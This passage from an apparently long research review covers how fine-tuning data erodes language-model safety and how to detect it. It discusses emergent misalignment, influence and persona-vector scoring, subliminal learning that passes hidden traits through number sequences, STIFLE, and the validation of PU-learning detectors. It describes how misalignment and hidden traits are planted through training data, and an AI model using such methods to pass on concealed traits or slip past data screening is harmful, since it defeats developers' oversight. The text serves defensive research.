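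For ∇φ, they weighted each answer by how far its rating was from the average for that question, so aligned and misaligned answers counted in opposite directions. This reduces the effect of features that all the answers share, such as being written in English. Pairing harmful references with refusals of the same requests has a similar purpose.

Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Each result is an average over 12 training runs. When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten groups by influence and trained on each group separately, the more influential groups generally produced more misalignment, so the ranking was also informative between its extremes.

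A content classifier would have been enough to detect the bad advice. WildGuard, a moderation model, rated every training example unsafe, and when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of good advice, it separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.9998. The influence scores had an AUC of only 0.917 but were at least as useful for filtering. Within the all-bad dataset, removing the 20% that WildGuard scored as most harmful made no significant difference. References chosen beforehand could therefore have identified bad advice, but probably not the most damaging examples.

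The most damaging examples also differ between models. For the automotive advice in a second dataset, different models' influence rankings mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using another model's scores, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. A company therefore could not assume that a list of damaging examples found using one model would suit another.

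### Damage that ordinary questions miss

To use the damaged model's answers as references, someone must also find harmful ones, which is harder when most of the training data is benign. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. But the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which made the context resemble the training data. With the same system prompt, the rate was 22.3% when 20% of the data was insecure code.

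The same pattern appeared with recipes. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. After training on it, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A searcher who tried only ordinary questions would have found almost no harmful answers to trace back to the data. To choose better questions, the searcher would need some idea of which data to suspect. In one of the original controls, Betley and colleagues had found no emergent misalignment when the users in the training data said they wanted insecure code for educational purposes. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the same data did become misaligned when the test prompts contained similar statements.

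### Flagging data with persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract the vector from a plain-language description of the trait. The searcher doesn't have to collect harmful references or wait for the damage to appear, but must know which trait to look for.

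*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of scoring training data with a persona vector v. The simpler one, the *vector filter*, is the dot product of v with the activations for a training example. The other, *projection difference*, has the same form as DataShield's score, with v in place of the compliance direction. It subtracts the activations for the model's own response, because training on an example changes little if the model would already have answered that way.

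Kowal and colleagues show that projection difference is a rough approximation of influence. It ignores H and replaces a matrix M with the identity matrix. M describes how a weight change made for one text alters the activations for another, so replacing it in effect assumes that a change learned from a math problem carries over unchanged to a question about revenge. This assumption is more plausible when the training data and the test questions are about similar things.

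The tests are consistent with this. Kowal and colleagues built four datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or math solutions with mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on filtered versions and had a language model rate the results for "evil" and sycophancy. With Qwen and the evil trait, the persona-vector scores beat standard influence functions on opinions and medical advice. On the math mistakes, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the bad examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions.

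*Concept influence*, which measures how much each training example contributes to activating the persona vector, worked best for that trait. It worked even when the subjects were far apart, but it uses answers from the fine-tuned model, so it can't be applied before training. It was also slower, taking 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for projection difference and 57 for the vector filter.

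On insecure code, training on the whole mixed dataset gave Qwen an evil score of only about 1 out of 100. Training on just the highest-scoring examples gave an evil score about ten times as high. Someone who trained only on the full mixture might have seen such a low score and not looked any further.

Persona vectors have also been useful on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues trained a Qwen2 base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic, and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. Some of this improvement may have come from using less data, since the score generally rose with the amount of training data.

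Other experiments suggest that persona directions might reveal damage that content filters miss. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. The creators of this data had already removed all answers that were overtly harmful or that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous. Four models trained on the rest still had misalignment rates between 16.7% and 35.0%, compared with at most 0.4% after training on harmless answers about the same subjects.

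Vetter and colleagues then analyzed the models' activations with sparse autoencoders, which break them down into many separate features. Training on the subtly harmful answers had strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. Increasing one such feature in a model trained on harmless answers raised its misalignment rate to 62%.

But training on text that activates a harmful feature doesn't necessarily do damage. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the features, they found stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, though training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. A filter based on the features might therefore delete a lot of harmless fiction. This may be less of a problem in a fine-tuning pool, where every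 example is already an instruction and a response.

### Traits hidden in number sequences

In *subliminal learning*, the training data have no connection in meaning with the trait they pass on. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*:

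1. Tell a model, the *teacher*, that it loves a certain animal.
2. Have it continue 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. Discard malformed continuations and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the *student*, on these sequences.
5. Ask the student for its favorite animal, and compare its answers with those of a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

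The student often picks up the teacher's preference, and the effect was strongest for politicians. A Qwen student gave Donald Trump's name in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. In the original experiments, misalignment also passed from teacher to student, so preferences are a safe stand-in for more dangerous traits.

The numbers contain no obvious clue. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from a control teacher's, and its AUC was only 0.53. The classifier had labels for both kinds of data, whereas PU learning would have labels for only one. A more powerful classifier might do better, but openly harmful references would not help it, because they are no more similar to one set of numbers than to the other. Model judges can remove only associations they recognize. *Subliminal Learning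 Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to screen sequences for hidden references to cats, such as a 9 for nine lives or an 18 for hours of sleep.

The useful references would be other sequences from the same teacher. To collect them, a searcher would have to know that the teacher had an unwanted trait. It would then be simpler to reject all of the teacher's data.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect only with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and not when all the weights were trained. The effect was strongest when the addition was intermediate in size. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the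 wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

These limits are consistent with a theorem by Cloud and colleagues. The theorem shows that if the student and teacher share their original weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. It does not establish how far many ordinary steps will move them, or whether the movement will change the student's answers to a particular question.

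### Finding a trait nobody has named

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) propose STIFLE, a method for finding a subliminal trait without knowing what it is. It uses several datasets on different tasks, all from the same teacher. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the student on each dataset and records the change in weights. The teacher's trait should affect every change by a similar amount, while the skills needed for the tasks vary.

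If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix that describes how the changes vary around it, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

S⁻¹ Δ̄

Suppose there are only two independent directions, one for the trait and one for a skill. Across the datasets, the trait has an average strength of 1 with variance 0.01, and the skill has an average strength of 5 with variance 4. The average change points mostly toward the skill. But dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely toward the trait.

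To identify the trait, the searcher amplifies this direction in the model and reads its outputs. In tests of animal preferences with Qwen2.5-7B, the altered model began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and barely reduced performance on the tasks.

STIFLE needs no references, but it works only after training and requires several datasets from one teacher. It also assumes that the trait is more consistent across the datasets than any shared skill, and that the trait's strength doesn't vary with those skills. It outputs a direction in the weights that the searcher can remove from the model, rather than a list of examples to delete from the data.

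## Is there a true label to find, and how could a detector be tested?

A training example has a true label only for a particular model, pool, training setup and safety test. If any of these changes, an example that weakened safety may become harmless or even protective. Researchers can still test a detector against groups of examples whose effects they have measured, but nobody appears to have done this for PU learning.

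### The effect of a single example

Let A(D) be the attack success rate (ASR) of a model after training on a pool D. The result varies from run to run, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. The effect of an example z is therefore a difference between two averages over many runs:

effect(z) = E[A(D)] − E[A(D without z)]

If the effect is positive, z is safety-eroding. The definition is causal because it compares training runs that differ only in whether they include z.

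This effect is practically impossible to measure for a single example. Suppose the 5,000 eroding examples in the invented pool together raise the ASR by 50 percentage points and contribute equally, so each adds 0.01 points. If the ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a searcher would need about 720,000 runs with z and as many without it to get a standard error half the size of the effect.

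Variation of that size is realistic. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama 3.2 model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Repeated tests of a single trained model also gave different results, because its answers were partly random.

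Researchers have measured the effects of single examples in much smaller models. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduced the attribution method that SafeTulu's creators simplified, needed 2,550 training runs of the smallest GPT-2 model to test the removal of 50 examples. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that such effects can be distinguished from noise, but only by averaging over a very large number of runs. Individual labels may therefore exist even where observing them would take an impractical number of runs.

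### Why group effects need not add up

A group's effect is much easier to measure. Under the same assumptions, removing 500 eroding examples would lower the ASR by 5 points. Three runs with the group and three without it would give a standard error of 2.5 points.

But the effects of the members may not add up to the effect of the group. For example, a pool might contain two sets of similar how-to lists, with an ASR of 10% with neither set, 60% with either one, and 62% with both. Removing one set lowers the ASR by only 2 points, so each set seems almost harmless, but removing both lowers it by 52 points.

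*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports something like this. Training all the weights of Llama 3.1 on 100 Alpaca examples raised the ASR from 6.2% to 75.4%, while training on 5,000 gave 71.2%. If the effects had been additive, 5,000 examples would have raised the ASR by more than 3,000 percentage points. In a pool like this, even a filter that deleted 98% of the data might not lower the ASR if the remaining 100 examples resembled a random sample.

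With LoRA, the damage grew with the amount of data. The ASR was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

The combined effect of removing several examples can be close to the sum of their individual effects when the change to the pool is small. *MAGIC* (2025) describes a method that estimates how changing each example's weight would affect the outcome of a fixed training run. For a Gemma 2B model trained on instruction data, the method's predictions of test loss after deleting a random 1% of the examples correlated at 0.97 with the actual losses. A safety filter that deletes 20% of a pool makes a far larger change, and the examples it deletes tend to resemble each other.

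### How the same data can do different damage

Several experiments have trained a model on the same data with gentler and harsher settings:

| Study | Model and data | What differed | ASR, gentler | ASR, harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2, Alpaca | Learning rate and batch size | 15.8% | 46.4% |
| Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* | Llama 2, Dolly | Learning rate, batch size and similar settings | 4.6% | 16.0% |
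| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Llama 3.1, 100 Alpaca examples | LoRA or all weights | 2.4% | 75.4% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that poor training choices often cause the loss of safety. When they used gentler settings, they trained for longer to compensate, and the model remained about as helpful on ordinary requests.

People who fine-tune models may still have good reason to choose harsher settings. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two learning rates, one ten times the other, for three models trained on seven specific tasks. The higher rate weakened safety considerably more in all three models on most tasks, but it also usually made them more accurate at the task.

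The same example can make one model more likely to comply with harmful requests and another less likely. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests, often twice as many, after training on the harmless data in any language except Irish. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters complied with fewer after training on the data in any language except Chinese. The Qwen result may partly reflect a general loss of ability, since the model also complied with fewer ordinary requests.

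Whether training examples count as protecting or weakening safety also depends on the safety test. A larger Gemma model trained in languages other than English generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English but with many more in the language of its training data.

Part of the explanation may be how far an example departs from what the model would already do. Fraser and colleagues had a Llama model answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on its own answers. This did much less damage than training on the original answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that the harm from benign data can also depend on whether the model would at first have refused the request.

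The rest of the pool can also have a large influence. *DataRx* added refusals and other safety examples equal to 1% of the task data. Llama 3's average ASR across the seven tasks was 59.2% when these examples were chosen at random, and 13.7% when they were the ones that differed most from the model's own responses in how strongly they signaled refusal. The task data were the same in both cases, so the damage they did depended heavily on which safety examples were added.

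### Fixed labels in PU learning

PU learning assumes that each example belongs to a class before anyone trains a classifier. In Elkan and Noto's protein experiment, a protein was involved in signaling or it wasn't, whatever else the database contained. But whether a training example erodes safety depends on how training on it affects a particular model, so the class prior π does too.

The Llama 3.1 experiment shows how much π could vary with the training method. When training changed all the weights, almost any set of 100 Alpaca examples seemed to greatly weaken safety. Random examples gave an ASR of 76.2%, and the 100 that He and colleagues' gradient ranking rated least dangerous still gave 52.7%, so most of Alpaca might count as eroding. With LoRA, 100 examples left the ASR slightly below its original value, so perhaps hardly any of Alpaca would count.

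The effects are also a matter of degree. In DataShield, Zhang and colleagues attribute the growing tendency to comply to the cumulative effect of all the training examples, some of which contribute more than others. A yes-or-no label therefore requires a cutoff, and a lower cutoff gives a higher π.

The searcher can make the labels definite by fixing the model, the settings, the safety test and the smallest effect that counts. Even then, the labels would apply only to the original pool. In the example with two sets of lists, removing one set raises the effect of the other from 2 points to 50. A searcher who removes thousands of examples may therefore need to reassess the rest.

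### What selection and removal tests can miss

A detector can pass a selection test after finding very few of the eroding examples. Suppose it puts 100 damaging lists at the top of the invented pool and orders everything else at random. Training on those 100 might produce a very high ASR, even though they are only 2% of the 5,000 eroding examples. The test also measures what the lists do on their own, which may differ from what they do among 99,900 other examples. Harsh settings make the test less informative, because if random examples already give an ASR of 76%, even a perfect detector has little room to do better.

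Removal tests are closer to what the searcher wants to know, but they combine several effects. A filter may remove eroding examples, useful examples and refusals that protect the model. It also leaves less data, which means fewer training steps if the number of passes stays the same. If the filter deletes many refusals, the test may understate how well the filter finds eroding examples. The test may also miss that a filter removed 90% of the eroding examples, because the remaining 10% may be enough to keep the ASR just as high.

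Removing the same number of random examples helps separate the detector's contribution from the effect of having less data. Reddy and colleagues included this control when they tested SafeTulu. They also used three seeds, two kinds of attack, a test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and several capability tests. Their removal test is therefore one of the more thorough ones, but it did not include a control matched for length and format.

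Such a control would remove random examples with the same mix of lengths and formats as the flagged ones. It matters because detectors often rank particular kinds of text highly, as DataShield did with open-ended questions. If removing these random examples worked as well as removing the flagged ones, the searcher could use a simple rule about length and format instead of a detector.

Three seeds may not be enough to detect small differences. The range that Fraser and colleagues observed suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Even with five runs per filter, the difference between two filters would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. *AsFT* (2025) found that two defenses using additional training data worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, which is a reason to vary the settings as well as the seed.

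A second safety benchmark can reveal damage that the first misses, as the multilingual results show. The ASR also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a Mistral model's responses to requests for hate speech became more toxic on average, while the toxicity of a Llama model's responses changed much less even though the model complied more often.

Over-refusal matters because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that adding benign data to the safety training of models that reason step by step before answering greatly reduced over-refusal, while the ASR stayed between 4.0% and 7.3%. A filter that removes too much ordinary data could increase over-refusal and so appear to improve safety. Capability tests guard against a similar mistake, since a badly damaged model may be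 unable to give a useful answer to any request, harmful or not.

### Validating a PU classifier without negatives

All these tests require repeated training of the language model. PU researchers have cheaper ways to compare classifiers, using only held-out references and a held-out part of the pool. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* examines two such measures. For references from a separate source, the *proxy accuracy* is

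2πr + (1 − u)

where r is the share of held-out references that the classifier flags and u is the share of the held-out pool. To see why this works, let t be the share of harmless examples that the classifier correctly leaves alone. Under SCAR, the unflagged share of the pool is

1 − u = π(1 − r) + (1 − π)t

Substituting this into the formula gives πr + (1 − π)t + π, which is the true accuracy plus π. Because π is the same for every classifier, the classifier with the highest proxy accuracy also has the highest true accuracy, apart from sampling error. The rule in the earlier worked case flagged 90% of the references and 6% of the pool, so its proxy accuracy is 1.03. Subtracting π = 0.05 gives a true accuracy of 98%, which matches the 98,000 correct decisions in that table.

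The *proxy AUC* is the probability that a random reference ranks above a random pool example. It treats the whole pool as harmless. Under SCAR, it equals (1 − π) times the true AUC, plus π/2, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as the true AUC even if the searcher doesn't know π.

If the references were taken from the pool, the benchmark adds them back when it computes the flagged share. The same correction helps during training. On one task with CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised nnPU's accuracy from 82.0% to 85.5% and raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the unbiased PU risk from 80.2% to 85.9%. It worsened results for a few other combinations of method and task.

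The benchmark compared 17 algorithms on four datasets, and none was best on every task and measure. Some of the early, simple methods did well. The best way to choose settings depended on the goal. One method, with settings chosen by proxy AUC, ranked the CIFAR-10 images well, with an AUC of 92.6%, but its accuracy was only 50.0%. This can happen because the proxy AUC does not depend on the classifier's cutoff.

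The proxy accuracy was a good substitute for true labels when choosing settings. On the same task, using true labels raised test accuracy by less than 3 points for every method but one. However, this benchmark's labeled positives were a random sample.

Most published tests of PU methods are artificial in a similar way. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (2022) found that 42 of the 51 papers it reviewed started with fully labeled data and hid some of the positive labels. This gives researchers true labels to check results against. With real PU data, they must estimate performance from the labeled positives, and the usual estimates assume SCAR.

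### How validation inherits the bias of the references

Bekker and colleagues warn that people may label the most obvious positives. Held-out references would then have the same bias as the training references, so testing a detector on them couldn't show whether it misses the kinds of examples that both sets leave out.

Consider two detectors for the invented pool. One finds only the 200 openly harmful examples, while the other finds all 5,000 eroding examples. Neither makes any false accusations, and both flag every held-out reference, because the references are all openly harmful. Even with the correct π of 5%, both proxy measures favor the worse detector:

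| Detector finds | Proxy accuracy | True accuracy | Proxy AUC | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 openly harmful examples | 1.098 | 95.2% | 0.999 | 0.52 |
| All 5,000 eroding examples | 1.050 | 100% | 0.975 | 1.00 |

The better detector scores worse because the measures count each benign-looking example it finds as a false alarm. In the first row, subtracting π from the proxy accuracy gives an impossible 104.8%, which is a warning sign. But a searcher who instead subtracted the 0.2% estimated from the references would get exactly 100% and miss the problem.

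A statistical test of SCAR might not expose the problem either. The procedure in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* first identifies likely positives in the unlabeled data, then checks whether the labeled positives look like a random sample of all the positives. If the first step finds only the openly harmful examples, the references will resemble them and the test may pass, because the comparison leaves out the positives that the first step missed.

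### An experiment with planted examples

To test PU learning directly, a researcher could plant examples with known effects in an otherwise safe pool. The safe examples might come from Orca, a public collection of instructions and responses. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 50,000 Orca examples, the ASR was 0.19%, compared with 18.46% when they used about the same number of Alpaca examples. The researcher would have to confirm that Orca is equally safe for the model and settings in the experiment.

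A pool of 50,000 could have the same proportions as the invented one, with 100 openly harmful examples and 2,400 benign-looking eroding ones. The benign-looking examples might come in four groups of 600, such as lists, arithmetic, brainstorming and short coding tasks. The experiment would have five steps:

1. Train the model on the safe pool with and without each candidate group, using at least five seeds. Keep only the groups that clearly raise the ASR, and measure their combined effect as well.
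2. Add harmless examples with similar formats and lengths, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognizing lists. The model's own answers to similar questions are good candidates, but the researcher would have to check that they do little damage.
3. Prepare three sets of references, all the same size and all kept out of the pool. One is a random sample of every kind of eroding example, which satisfies SCAR. Another contains only openly harmful examples. The third contains openly harmful examples and lists, but no other benign-looking kind.
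4. Give each detector the same features, whether text, gradients or activations. Choose the settings of the PU methods using only proxy measures, as a real searcher would have to.
5. Compare each estimate of π with the true 5%, and count how many examples of each kind the detector finds. Then run removal tests with the controls described above.

Comparing the three sets of references would show why a method fails. If nnPU finds the planted examples with representative references but not with openly harmful ones, the choice of references caused the failure. If it fails with both, the features or the method are inadequate, and better references alone won't solve the problem. The third set would show whether labeled examples of damaging lists help a detector find damaging arithmetic. If they do, a small collection of confirmed benign-looking examples might be very useful.

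The researcher should also run the removal tests with every planted eroding example deleted. The resulting ASR would be the best a detector could achieve by finding them all. With three detectors and five seeds throughout, the experiment would take at least 100 training runs for each model and setting.

This experiment labels groups of examples, and some examples in a damaging group may be harmless. The researcher could split each group at random and measure the halves again, which would show whether the damage is spread widely or comes from a few examples. A method like MAGIC might give finer estimates, but its published results concern test loss, so someone would first have to show that it can predict changes in the ASR.
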